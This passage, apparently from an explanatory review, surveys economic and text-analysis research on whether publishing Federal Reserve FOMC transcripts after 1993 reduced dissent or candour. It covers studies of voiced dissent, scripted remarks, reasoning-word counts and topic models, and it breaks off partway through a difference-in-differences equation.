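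The model also leaves out two important features of the real committee, as Swank and colleagues acknowledge. Members are equals in the model, but Greenspan dominated the FOMC. The model also allows only fully open or fully closed debates, while the Fed chose to release transcripts after five years. Because the model omits this delay, Swank and colleagues expect it to overstate the effect of the 1993 change.

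### Who should change, and in which part of the meeting

These theories would be hard to distinguish using only the average member's behaviour. Their predictions differ more clearly about which members will change their behaviour and in which part of the meeting.

| Explanation | Who should change most | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Newcomers | More preparation, mainly in the economic discussion |
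| Conformity | Newcomers | Less disagreement, mainly in the policy discussion |
| Exaggeration | Members who know their own ability, probably veterans | More disagreement, mainly in the policy discussion |
| Pre-meetings | Governors | Less disagreement among governors, whatever their experience |

The first prediction is less certain than Hansen and colleagues suggest. They say that in Holmström's model better observation clearly has a larger effect on people early in their careers. That holds when outsiders already know a lot about a member compared with what the new evidence adds, but it can fail when the new evidence is very precise. In the one-period case, if the precision of the evidence, h_ε, rises from 3 to 9, the newcomer's incentive rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and the veteran's from 0.25 to 0.50. The veteran responds more because the newcomer's incentive is already close to its maximum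 of 1. A transcript published after five years is probably not such precise evidence, but the prediction depends on that judgement.

Prepared statements offer another possible test. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that if members responded to publicity mainly by herding, they would bring fewer prepared statements to the meeting, since they would want to hear Greenspan before committing themselves. More prepared statements would then suggest pre-meetings. But they could equally suggest discipline, because a member who has studied harder may also write more down. The argument is also weaker for the economic discussion, where Greenspan said little and members had nobody in particular to wait for.

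Swank and colleagues looked in the voting and speaking records for a larger change among governors than among presidents, which would favour the pre-meeting explanation. Such a difference wouldn't be conclusive, since governors and presidents also have different outsiders to impress. Comparing newcomers with veterans among the presidents alone avoids much of this problem, because the presidents took no part in the Board's Monday discussions.

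## The first tests, 2004 to 2008: less voiced dissent

To test these theories, economists needed to know who had disagreed with the chair at each meeting, including members who then voted for his proposal. Ellen Meade, then at the London School of Economics, compiled the record that the first studies used.

### Counting the disagreement that votes hide

Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, began with 40 meetings from 1992 to 1996. She read what each member said in the policy discussion, where most named the interest rate they wanted, and compared it with Greenspan's opening proposal. She counted anyone who wanted a different rate as voicing dissent, and the few who stated no view as agreeing.

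Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, extended the record to the 72 regular meetings from 1989 to 1997. She also coded members' views on the policy "bias", which the committee adopted alongside the interest rate from 1983 to 1999 to signal whether the next move was more likely to be up or down, or equally likely to be either.

Voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 percent of the time, but dissented in only 7.5 percent of their official votes. Presidents without a vote disagreed with the rate 19.3 percent of the time. Both groups disagreed about the bias close to 20 percent of the time.

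These are corrected figures. Meade's article originally put disagreement over the rate at 28 percent for voters and 34 percent for non-voters, until the economists Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni pointed out an error to her. The abstract of *The FOMC* still has a figure "on the order of 30 percent", and later papers have repeated it. Voters did voice more disagreement than their votes showed, but the gap was much smaller than those papers suggest.

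Meade suggests several reasons why a member might object aloud and then vote yes. The member might think a small difference not worth a formal dissent, or worry that many dissents would weaken the Fed. The chair also has to defend the decision before Congress. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) suggests that public dissent also harms the dissenter, and finds that the chair's preferred rate change is reflected almost one for one in the decision.

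An objection that loses today can still affect the next decision. Former governor Laurence Meyer wrote in his memoir that "seeds were sown at one meeting and harvested at the next" (quoted in Bätje, Eichler and Lähner, 2016, *Voting Power in the FOMC*). If members stop voicing objections they don't intend to vote on, the committee may therefore lose something even though every vote comes out the same.

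A member may also object and then vote yes as part of a bargain. Meade found that the bias helped the committee reach consensus, because a member who disliked the proposed rate might accept it in return for a signal that the next move would go the other way. So a gap between a member's words and vote doesn't prove that the member was hiding anything.

Voiced dissent is still an incomplete measure of disagreement. A president who describes a weak local economy in the economic discussion and then accepts a rate rise counts as agreeing. Greenspan also had a good idea of what his colleagues would accept. The committee adopted the rate he first proposed at all 40 meetings in Meade's earlier study, and she thought his proposals already reflected the likely consensus. Her data therefore include only the disagreement that remained after he had taken their views into account.

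### Meade and Stasavage's test

Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage then studied the effect of the transcripts. In *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), they proposed that members who care about their careers become more reluctant to disagree when outsiders can read the debate. In their model, members speak in turn and may herd, like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

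They tested this on Meade's data and found that publication had changed members' willingness to dissent on both the interest rate and the bias. Meade and Stasavage (2008) reached the same conclusion in the final version, published in the *Economic Journal*. According to Lähner's summary in *Inconsistent voting behavior in the FOMC* (2014), the probability of dissent fell significantly after 1993, both in the policy discussion and in the formal vote. But Meade and Stasavage found only weak evidence that members changed how often they objected aloud and then voted yes.

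They also found, as Bätje and colleagues report it, that presidents without a vote became more likely to voice disagreement after 1993. This fits less well with the idea that transcripts discourage dissent. The transcripts name voters and non-voters alike, so a general fear of being read should have made both groups more cautious. Differences in personality can't easily explain the contrast either, since most presidents move in and out of voting years.

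Something besides the transcripts may have put pressure on voters in particular. For example, Greenspan may have wanted a united vote behind the new same-day announcements. Alternatively, non-voters may have used the transcript to show their independence because they had no vote to show it with. If the first explanation is right, the transcripts had less effect on voters than the fall in dissent suggests.

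Meade was cautious about the wider lesson. In her 2006 article *Dissent and Disagreement on the Fed's FOMC*, she asked whether more transparency could be harmful in some circumstances, and her answer was "maybe" in the Fed's case.

### Dissent before and after 1993

Swank and colleagues used the same data to look for signs of pre-meetings. They compared the four years before 1993 with the four years after, and left out 1993 because it was unclear what members knew that year. Their counts cover only voting members. The figures for presidents below are the totals minus the figures for governors.

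| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 | none |
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| **Voiced dissents** | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| by presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| **Dissenting votes** | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| by presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| **Voiced dissents followed by a yes vote** | 27 | 16 | −41% |
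| by governors | 9 | 3 | −67% |
| by presidents | 18 | 13 | −28% |
| **Meetings with three or more voiced dissents** | 9 | 4 | −56% |
| **Meetings with three or more dissenting votes** | 4 | 0 | −100% |

Voiced dissent fell from about 15 percent of opinions to about 8 percent. If the opinions were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 80 times. They were not, because members in the same meeting influence one another, and someone who wants higher rates in March often still wants them in May. The evidence for a real fall is therefore weaker than that calculation implies, though still fairly good.

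Dissents voiced by members who then voted yes matter most for candour, because these members' doubts appear in the transcript but not in the public voting record. There were 27 such dissents before 1993 and 16 afterwards.

Swank and colleagues describe this as speech and votes converging. They converged because fewer members voiced dissent, not because members became readier to vote for what they said they wanted. Members who did voice dissent went on to vote yes about as often as before, 56 percent of the time before 1993 and 59 percent afterwards.

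(The rows for votes and speech don't match exactly. In the earlier period 21 members who objected aloud also voted no, yet the committee recorded 35 dissenting votes. Lähner found that members who voiced agreement and then voted no did so only over the bias, which probably accounts for the other 14.)

Lähner later extended the count to 2008, adding Ben Bernanke's first years as chair. Members objected and then voted yes in 7.1 percent of votes up to October 1993, and in 4.5 percent after that. When he controlled for members' experience, careers and political appointment, and for national and regional economic conditions, the estimated fall was still about three percentage points. It was largest among members with little experience on the committee, as the career-concerns theory predicts.

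Lähner's result makes it less likely that a few unusual years in the 1990s explain the whole decline. But his comparison treats late 1993 to 2008 as one period, so it attributes the effects of any other lasting change that his controls miss to the transcripts. Some of his estimates for smaller groups also depend on very few people. The probability for women, for instance, appears to have dropped by 31.6 percentage points, but hardly any women sat on the committee before 1994.

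### Did the debate move out of the meeting?

After 1993, governors voiced only five dissents in 32 meetings. Swank and colleagues expected such a large fall among governors if pre-meetings had replaced some of the open debate.

The counts are too small to establish this difference between the groups on their own. Governors account for 12 of the 21 voiced dissents that disappeared, and presidents for the other nine. A contrast as large as the one between 71 and 29 percent could arise by chance more than one time in ten. In Lähner's longer record, yes votes after an objection fell from 5.4 to 3.0 percent of votes for governors and from 9.4 to 6.6 percent for presidents. The proportional fall is again larger for governors, but not by much.

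The testimony about private talks is more direct. Meyer wrote that Greenspan visited the governors "to ensure that he has the votes" for his recommendation. The governors questioned one another at the Monday Board meetings that replaced these visits, but members came to the FOMC the next day with "prepackaged presentations". Swank and colleagues also cite Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair from 1994 to 1996, who recalled that towards the end of Greenspan's time as chair, members vetted drafts of the committee's public statement before they met.

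Both men also described a norm of agreement. Blinder called the FOMC a "collegial" committee, whose members are expected to go along with the group's decision. Meyer wrote that once the majority view was clear, the committee was supposed to "rally around it". He never cast a dissenting vote. In a 1998 talk reproduced by the research firm Wrightson, he said that more than two dissents at a meeting were rare.

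Private talks certainly took place in the late 1990s, but it is much less clear whether the transcripts caused them. Meyer says Greenspan made the visits to secure votes, which a chair would want to do whether or not anyone kept a transcript. Governors such as Edward Kelley and Susan Phillips, who served both before and after 1993, would be better witnesses than Meyer, who arrived later, but Swank and colleagues cite no recollections from them.

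The committee's respect for the Sunshine Act also made a secret rehearsal by all 19 members unlikely, though members could still meet one-to-one. The presidents took no part in the Monday discussions, so those discussions can't directly explain why presidents voiced fewer dissents too. Telephone calls might explain it, or the presidents might have been less willing to argue with seven governors who had already agreed among themselves.

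If pre-meetings do explain the fall in voiced dissent among governors, the damage to the committee may have been modest, because a governor who persuades Greenspan before the meeting still influences the decision. But the presidents don't hear the argument, and it doesn't appear in the transcript released five years later.

### Was the economy simply easier to agree about?

Dissent might have fallen for reasons unrelated to publicity. Members argue less when the right decision is obvious, and the years after 1993 included a long expansion, while the earlier period included the recession of 1990–91. Swank and colleagues looked for signs that policy had become simpler, but found signs that it had become more complex.

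| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the interest rate | 5 | 10 |
| of which increases | 0 | 7 |
| Decisions that didn't follow the previous meeting's bias | 5 | 8 |
| Quarters outside the Taylor-rule range, varying the inflation measure | 2 | 3 |
| Quarters outside the Taylor-rule range, varying the output-gap measure | 7 | 12 |

A Taylor rule is a formula that recommends an interest rate from inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Economists measure both in several ways, so the formula gives a range of recommendations. Swank and colleagues counted how many of the 16 quarters in each period had an actual rate outside that range. They treated these quarters as times when policy was unusual or complicated.

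The count of rate changes is misleading. The Fed raised its rate in early 1989, then cut it from almost 10 percent that spring to 3 percent in September 1992, in more than 20 small steps. Many of these cuts came between regular meetings, so the figure of five probably covers only changes made at the meetings. Policy was therefore at least as active before 1993 as afterwards, and this row is not evidence that the later decisions were harder.

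The other checks are more useful, but they measure how unusual the policy was, and members can agree on an unusual policy. In 1994, for example, most members might have agreed that rates were plainly too low. A better check would measure how much members' forecasts differed before each meeting. If forecasts differed as much after 1993 as before, while voiced dissent fell, a calmer economy would be a poor explanation for the fall.

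Bätje and colleagues cite several studies which found that presidents tend to want higher rates than governors do. When the Fed switched from cutting rates to raising them in 1994, presidents should have had less reason to dissent and governors more. The switch could help explain the modest fall in presidents' voiced dissent, but it makes the larger fall among governors more surprising, unless the governors themselves had changed.

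### What else changed after 1993

In 1994 Blinder and Janet Yellen joined the Board, replacing David Mullins and Wayne Angell. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, argue that turnover brought in more moderate members, and that Greenspan may also have been trying harder to get agreement. They add that the fall in dissent was small and started from a low level. Voiced dissent did fall by only about six percentage points, but that was nearly half of its earlier level.

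Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes, in *Hawks and Doves at the FOMC*, used members' stated preferences to estimate how far each one leaned towards high or low rates. The median member's position stayed fairly stable from 1989 to 2007. This counts against a large shift in the committee's overall outlook, but it doesn't answer Gardner and Woolley's point, because dissent can fall sharply while the median stays the same if two moderates replace two outspoken members.

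Greenspan's growing authority might also have made members more willing to follow him. He had been chair for less than two years at the start of 1989 and for more than ten by the end of 1997. In her 2002 paper, Meade cites Krause's study of FOMC votes from 1967 to 1990, which found that dissent declined the longer a chair served. Krause thought this was because more of the Fed's officials had taken office during that chair's term.

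A decline of that kind should be gradual, and the omitted year, 1993, gives a rough way to check. Meade's corrected figures imply about 86 voiced dissents by voters from 1989 to 1997. Swank and colleagues count 75 without 1993, which leaves about 11 for that year, or 13 percent of opinions. That is much closer to the 15 percent of the previous four years than to the 8 percent of the next four. So dissent seems to have dropped around the end of 1993 instead of declining gradually as Greenspan gained experience, though 11 dissents in one year are too few to be sure.

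But the other changes of 1994 could explain an abrupt fall equally well, and before-and-after averages can't separate their effects from those of the transcripts. Iaryczower and colleagues later used a longer record, from 1970 to 2008, which includes other chairs and other periods of rising rates. But everyone on the committee learned about the transcripts at roughly the same time, so even the longer record has no group of unaware members for comparison.

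## Early text analysis, 2013 to 2017: more scripted, but no less reasoned?

Meade had compiled her record of dissent by hand. Researchers then began using software, which can process every word of every meeting, to study how the discussion as a whole had changed. Their findings seem to conflict. Some found that members deliberated less or sounded more alike after 1993, while others found that members gave reasons as often as before.

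### Members begin to read aloud

Participants noticed without any software that the meetings had become more scripted. In October 1993, Edward Boehne was unsure whether knowing about the transcripts would have changed anything. But in June 1998 he told the committee that he remembered "freewheeling debates" from before the release of the transcripts, and that most members now read prepared remarks about the economy and sometimes even about policy. He was unusually well placed to compare the two periods because he had attended meetings since the mid-1970s. *Deliberation and Monetary Policy* (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey, 2009) quotes his remarks at length.

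Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, had already told the committee in 1995 that publication had "some chilling effect" and that he saw many more people reading their statements. Ernest Patrikis, who left the New York Fed in 1998, wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2015 that a vigorous debate had become a "choreographed performance". (He was arguing against a proposal to audit the Fed, so he had a reason to stress the costs of openness.)

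Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed official, gave a less familiar explanation in a 2012 client note that Wrightson reproduces. From 1994, speakers received a rough draft of their remarks a few weeks after each meeting, and most discovered they were much less lucid than they had imagined. Some started to bring prepared remarks, and the others followed until nearly everyone was reading from a script. If Reinhart is right, members wrote scripts partly because they disliked seeing their own words on paper, years before any outsider could read them, and a longer publication lag would not have prevented that.

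Reinhart also thought that scripts changed when members could persuade one another. Because colleagues arrived with their views already typed, officials tried to influence them before the meeting, giving more speeches and interviews to signal what they would say. These resembled a pre-meeting, but investors could hear them too.

The transcripts support the testimony, though less dramatically. Cannon (2015), in *Sentiment of the FOMC*, split the text into comments and compared the 16 years before 1993 with the 16 years after. A comment is everything a speaker says until the next person speaks. The word counts exclude 100 very common words.

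| Average | 1977–1992 | 1994–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per meeting | 333 | 302 |
| Words per comment | 38 | 43 |
| Words per meeting | 12,731 | 13,102 |
| "Unique" words per meeting | 162 | 115 |

The number of comments fell by 9 percent and their length rose by 13 percent. Reading from scripts should produce fewer and longer comments, but these changes are modest for a debate that had supposedly become scripted.

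The fall in unique words is larger but harder to interpret. A 13,000-word meeting must contain more than 115 different words, so the figure is probably the vocabulary of the whole period divided by the number of meetings. Typing errors in the rough early transcripts could also have counted as extra words and exaggerated the fall.

### Less about policy, and more alike

Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's 2013 book, *Deliberating American Monetary Policy*, grew out of her work with Andrew Bailey, who later became governor of the Bank of England. Their 2009 paper covers about 2.3 million words of transcripts from 1979–81, 1991–93 and 1997–99. A program called Alceste divided each year's text into roughly sentence-length pieces and grouped the pieces that used similar words. The researchers read each group's most typical words and pieces and gave the group a label, such as the state of the economy in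 the districts. They then sorted the labels into two broad kinds, assessing the economy and deliberating about policy.

Deliberation made up 58 percent of the classified text in the first period, 55 percent in the second and 34 percent in the third. Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey offer two explanations for the decline and think both may be partly right. Publication may have driven the real debate into pre-meetings and left members to read out prepared texts. Or the Fed may have had less to debate by the late 1990s, because it had brought inflation down and knew better how to keep it low. Governors contributed more to the meetings in the late 1990s than they had around 1980, which doesn't fit the idea that the meetings had become a ritual.

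This study uses "deliberation" as the name of a topic rather than a way of talking. If a member argued closely about whether productivity was rising, that would have counted toward the share for assessing the economy. The fall in deliberation from 55 to 34 percent therefore means that the committee spent more of its meetings on the economy, which could also happen if members came better prepared. The study leaves out 1994 to 1996, so it can't show when the change happened.

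The categories are somewhat unstable. Discussion of monetary strategy averaged 30 percent of the classified text in the Volcker years, disappeared in 1991–93 and returned at 18 percent in 1997–99. The researchers suggest that strategy was more settled in the early 1990s. But the program processed each year separately, so it may also have grouped similar passages differently from year to year. On average, it left almost a quarter of the text unclassified.

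*FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency* (Acosta, 2015) used latent semantic analysis on transcripts and minutes from 1976 to 2008. This method counts how often each word occurs in each document, then compresses the table of counts so that words that tend to occur in the same documents are treated as partly interchangeable. A speech about "jobs" and another about "unemployment" can then be rated similar even if they share few words. Each text becomes a point in a space, and the distance between two points measures how much their content differs.

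By this measure the Fed became more transparent after 1993, but individual members' contributions varied less in content. Acosta called this conformity. An earlier version of the paper, Acosta's 2014 Stanford thesis, had described the same result as a decline in deliberation. The statistic doesn't directly show either one. Members might sound alike because they are hiding their views, because they agree, or because the presidents have all started reading out regional reports with the same outline.

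Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg compared the transcripts with the public summaries of the same meetings. As they explain in *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), staff had always written the summaries for the public. If members started speaking for the public too, the two texts should become more similar, and after the reform they did.

The researchers traced most of the convergence to changes in the meetings, although the summaries could also have changed, since readers would now be able to check them against the transcripts. Very few words accounted for almost all of the convergence. Members said "growth", "market" and "inflation" more often, and "think" much less often. If this is right, some of the extra transparency that Acosta measured may have come from members talking more like the minutes, rather than from minutes conveying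 the discussion better.

Egesdal and colleagues also tested whether members had merely swapped terms for synonyms. They used an economics dictionary and treated words as similar if they appeared in each other's definitions. Most of the change remained after this adjustment. They suggest that members turned to subjects the public cares about because they hoped to lead the Fed one day, or at least to sell books and speeches.

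The fall in "think" is the most interesting result for candour, because Greenspan had warned that members would stop putting forward new ideas tentatively. "I think" often marks a tentative idea, but it is also a verbal habit that people drop when they write and that an editor might cut. The researchers say the history of transcription rules out a change in how staff recorded the talk. The light editing that began at about this time might still have removed some uses of "think", but it is unlikely to have added uses of "inflation".

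### Counting reasons

Gardner and Woolley tried to measure argument more directly. They define deliberation as people justifying their positions and evaluating the justifications of others. They built a dictionary of words and phrases associated with reasoning, drawing on sources such as writers' guides to terms that introduce premises and conclusions, like "because" and "therefore". They then used a program to calculate the share of sentences containing at least one of these terms in each meeting from 1978 to 2007.

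A dictionary of this kind is useful only if it can distinguish reasoning from other talk. The researchers therefore compared the FOMC with speech from other settings, including everyday English conversations, CNN documentary series, President Nixon's secret tapes, presidential debates from ten years between 1960 and 2012, public debates meant to persuade an audience, and speeches and testimony from a financial regulator. A working dictionary should find few reasoning terms in small talk and more in formal argument. This is a sensible check, but the formal sources are mostly rehearsed and meant for an audience, so a dictionary that passes may partly be detecting preparation.

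The share of sentences with reasoning terms rose from 14.3 percent before the transcripts became known to 18.6 percent afterwards. The increase began almost exactly when Greenspan became chair in August 1987, six years too early for publication to explain it.

They then ran a regression, which estimates how each factor is related to the reasoning share while holding the others constant. It took account of:

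- who chaired the committee and how long its members had served;
- the state of the economy;
- whether the committee changed its interest rate and whether anyone voted against the decision;
- how often members expressed disagreement and how equally they took part in the discussion.

With these controls, publication had no significant effect on reasoning. Dating the change to the committee's formal decision, instead of to the first long discussion of the transcripts, would have led to the same conclusion.

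The last two controls, disagreement and equality, could have hidden some harm. If publication made members disagree less, and less disagreement led to less reasoning, a regression that held disagreement constant would miss that effect. The researchers therefore removed the two controls, separately and together, and the main findings stayed the same. They also found that publication had no significant effect on either disagreement or equality.

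That last result seems to conflict with the fall in voiced dissent that Meade and Stasavage found. But Gardner and Woolley used a computer to detect disagreement across 30 years of meetings, and this method could easily miss a drop in objections to the chair's proposal among all the other disagreements in a meeting.

The finding of no effect also depends heavily on Greenspan. He was the only chair who served both before and after October 1993, so once the regression allows for differences between chairs, it mainly compares his first six years with his last twelve. An insignificant estimate doesn't rule out a small loss or gain. Still, the committee gave reasons more often than it had under Greenspan's predecessors, so it doesn't look like the "nearly unproductive" one he had predicted.

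Leadership mattered more than publication in this model, and the chairmanships of Volcker and Greenspan both showed significant effects. Members also used more reasoning terms when they took part more equally and when they disagreed more often. These are associations with several possible explanations. People who disagree have to explain why, but a difficult decision might produce both disagreement and explanation. The estimate for each chair also includes anything else that changed when that chair took over, such as how meetings ran.

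Publication did immediately make members speak less informally. They used fewer contractions such as "I'm" and "you've", but Gardner and Woolley found that this effect mostly wore off. Members addressed one another by name as often as before, and the speaker changed as often too. These signs of conversation are evidence against the bleakest descriptions of members reading at one another. They don't contradict the testimony about scripts, because a member can write a script in a conversational style and still talk to colleagues after reading it out.

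### How a script can score well

Word lists can misjudge even a simple remark. Cannon cites Greenspan's remark that it was an "interesting question" when a long-term trend would begin to affect money supply data. Most people would call this neutral, but a dictionary built for product reviews scored it as positive because of "interesting", and one built from company filings scored it as negative because of "question".

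Counting reasoning words creates a different problem, because a speech can score highly without responding to anything said in the meeting. Suppose a Reserve Bank president tells the committee that trucking firms in her district have just lost a third of their orders. The next president reads out a page he typed before the meeting: "Because demand is strong, firms are hiring. Wages will therefore rise. For these reasons, I support the increase." All three sentences contain a reasoning term, so the speech scores 100 percent, even though he changed nothing in response to her report.

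Now suppose he puts the page down and asks her whether the lost orders were for exports. She says most were for local shops. "Mine are falling too," he says. "I'd wait." This exchange scores zero, even though her evidence has changed his mind.

The scripted speech may be candid, since the speaker may believe every word of it. But he has not responded to his colleague, and Gardner and Woolley's definition of deliberation includes evaluating what others say. Their dictionary can detect that a speaker gave a reason, but not whether the speaker was responding to anyone. Counting speaker changes helps only a little, because even "thank you" counts as a turn.

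Later researchers have tried to measure influence more directly. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, who had found the error in Meade's figures, worked with Linh Tran to extract each member's voiced policy stance from the transcripts. Their *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* allows for members responding to one another between rounds of a meeting and between meetings. The results suggest that members learn from one another within a meeting, so the meetings were probably more than a series of monologues. But an overall learning effect doesn't show whether publication weakened that learning.

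### Silence, untruth and private talks

The studies' findings are compatible, because members could read from scripts more often, spend more time on the economy, sound more alike and still give as many reasons as before. Witnesses who knew the committee before and after 1993 agree that members used more scripts, so the evidence for that change is good. The evidence that members became less candid is much weaker, because each measure would miss some ways of hiding their views.

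| Measure | Saying less | Saying something untrue | Reasoning where no record is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of talk about policy (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey) | Detectable if members cut the policy debate short | Not detectable | Detectable if the debate leaves the meeting, but looks the same as silence |
| Variation between members (Acosta) | Detectable if members drop what sets them apart | Not detectable | Detectable if members arrive with an agreed line, but looks the same as silence |
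| Similarity to public summaries (Egesdal and colleagues) | Detectable if members avoid subjects that the summaries also avoid | Not detectable | Mostly missed |
| Share of sentences with reasoning terms (Gardner and Woolley) | Missed if members give other, safer reasons instead | Not detectable | Missed if members repeat their arguments for the record |

None of these methods can detect an untrue reason, because a false argument uses the same vocabulary as a sincere one.

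Gardner and Woolley (2016), in *Measuring Deliberative Conditions*, point out that FOMC members scarcely mentioned credit default swaps before mid-2007 and did not discuss them at any length until January 2008. These contracts, which insure lenders against default, were among the most troubled in the financial crisis. Some members may have kept worries to themselves, but it seems likelier that most had not seen the danger, and the transcripts would look the same either way.

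## Hansen, McMahon and Prat: preparation rose and debate narrowed

Most of the early text studies compared the committee's average behaviour before and after 1993, so they couldn't show whether the members with the most to prove had changed the most. Hansen and colleagues addressed this in a 2018 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* by comparing newcomers with veterans, separately for the economic and policy discussions. After 1993, newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion and then took less part in the policy discussion. The evidence for both changes is fairly good, but it is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that the gain from the first was at least as large as the loss from the second.

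### From transcripts to topics

The researchers used all 149 meetings of the Greenspan era to work out what members talked about. To test the effect of publicity, they used only the meetings from 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993. This left 920 of 1,220 observations, each covering one member at one meeting.

The economic and policy discussions from the Greenspan era contain 26,645 statements and 24,314 different words. A statement is everything one person says until somebody else speaks. To make the text manageable, the researchers dropped very common and very rare words, joined phrases such as "labor market" into single terms, and cut the remaining words down to stems, so that "prefers" and "preference" both became "prefer". This left 8,206 stems. They also dropped "think", because members said it too often for it to help distinguish statements. The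 topic measures therefore can't detect a change that Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg had found, which is that members said "think" much less after 1993.

The program counts the stems in each statement and ignores their order. McMahon and Hansen illustrate the problem in *A Primer on Text Mining for Economists* with two sentences that have the same word counts, "text mining is more fun than coal mining" and "coal mining is more fun than text mining". The method can therefore be used to identify what a member talked about, but not what the member claimed.

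The researchers' main tool was latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that treats each statement as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of words with a probability attached to each. Suppose there are only four stems and two topics, one about prices and one about jobs:

| Stem | Probability in the prices topic | Probability in the jobs topic | Probability in a statement that is 25% prices and 75% jobs |
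|---|---|---|---|
| price | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| wage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| hire | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.2375 |
| layoff | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.2375 |

The last column comes from the model's central formula:

p(d,v) = Σ θ(d,k) × β(k,v), added up over all topics k

- p(d,v) is the probability that any given word in statement d is the word v.
- θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in statement d.
- β(k,v) is the probability of word v within topic k.

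For "price", this gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225.

The program is given only the words and must estimate both the topics and the shares. Hansen and colleagues explain in a 2015 draft that it begins by assigning every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the words thousands of times and reassigns each one. A word is more likely to go to a topic that already has many of the other words in the same statement, or many of that word's appearances elsewhere. Words that tend to occur together gradually collect in the same topic. Unlike a fixed word list, the program can adjust to context, so "wage" will probably end up in the jobs topic when it appears beside "layoff" and in the prices topic when it appears beside "price".

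The researchers settled on 40 topics, which they found easier to interpret than the 70 that best predicted unseen text. They added labels such as inflation, trade and commodity prices afterwards, and these labels barely affect the results. The topics seem to match real subjects. In the 2015 draft, which used 50 topics, one about central bank communication took up about 2 percent of a typical meeting but more than 20 percent of the November 1993 meeting, when members had to decide what to do about the transcripts.

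### Measuring similarity and predicted dissent

Some topics reveal little about policy. Regional conditions, for example, took up more of the economic discussion than any other topic simply because every Reserve Bank president reports on a region. To find the topics that matter, Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record, which shows in 1,205 cases whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposed rate or wanted a lower or higher one. They ran a regression that predicted these positions from the topics a member had discussed, with a penalty that removed weak predictors. The regression kept twelve topics from the economic discussion and ten from the policy discussion.

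They used the same regression to measure conformity. For each member at each meeting, it estimates the probability that someone who discussed the same mix of topics in the policy discussion would not voice dissent. Unlike Meade's yes-or-no coding, this predicted non-dissent can show small shifts. But it is a guess based on subject matter, so a member who talks at length about a weak economy and then accepts a rate rise may look like a dissenter.

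The researchers also measured how similar each member's mix of topics was to the committee's average mix. They used three formulas, and the choice of formula matters. The dot product multiplies the member's share of each topic by the committee's share and adds up the results. The Bhattacharyya coefficient takes the square root of each product before adding. Suppose the committee spends 60 percent of its time on inflation and 40 percent on jobs. One member divides her time the same way, and another talks only about inflation.

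| | Same mix as the committee | Only inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 1.00 | √0.6 = 0.77 |

The dot product gives a higher similarity score to the member with one subject than to the member who matches the committee perfectly, so it partly measures narrowness. The Bhattacharyya coefficient and the third formula don't have this problem. The third formula is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate another.

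Two members can also discuss the same topic and disagree about it, for instance if one says inflation is under control and the other says it is a serious risk. Hansen and colleagues checked how much this mattered in their 2015 draft by comparing each member's topics with Greenspan's. Members whose topics were closer to his were less likely to voice dissent, according to Meade's record. Overlap therefore goes with agreement on average, but not in every case.

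### What changed on average

Hansen and colleagues first estimated how much the 19 members changed on average. They allowed for recessions, uncertainty about economic policy, the length of the meeting and the number of members with PhDs.

| Average change per member after October 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Statements | −10% (n.s.) | −15.7% |
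| Questions | −2.5% (n.s.) | −29.4% |
| Numbers | +53.2% | +44.6% |
| Predicted non-dissent | not measured | −1.3% (n.s.) |

(Here and below, "n.s." marks a figure that is not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.)

In the policy discussion, the average number of statements each member made per meeting fell by about one, from 6.31. Members spoke for longer, asked fewer questions and quoted more figures, as one would expect of people reading from prepared texts.

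Participants disagree about how much had changed. The 2015 draft by Hansen and colleagues quotes interviews from Schonhardt-Bailey's book. Governor Lawrence Lindsey said the speeches had all become set pieces and the deliberative process was ruined. Donald Kohn, the committee's most senior staff member at the time, thought prepared statements had become longer and much more common. He recalled that Thomas Melzer, president of the St. Louis Fed, read his statement in a monotone at the first meeting after the discovery, to make a point. But Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, thought the transcripts had never inhibited the give-and-take. The fall in questions supports Lindsey's and Kohn's accounts more than Jordan's.

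The lack of change in predicted non-dissent is harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence that voiced dissent among voting members fell by 44 percent. One reason may be that the new sample includes members without a vote, who seem to have voiced more dissent after 1993. Another possible reason is that the prediction relies on each topic being equally good evidence of dissent before and after the change. If members kept raising the same worries but stopped saying they wanted a different rate, actual dissent would fall while predicted dissent stayed the same.

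Hansen and colleagues put little weight on any of these averages as a test of career concerns. Editors might have removed small interjections from the later transcripts, which would reduce the number of statements. The topics also rise and fall with the business cycle. The Taylor rule appeared in 1993, which could have made discussion narrower and more technical at every central bank, whether or not it published transcripts.

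### Comparing newcomers with veterans

The researchers' answer was a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed and so removes whatever affected both alike. Their equation is:

y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η × FedExp(i,t) + φ × D(t) × FedExp(i,t) + ε(i,t)

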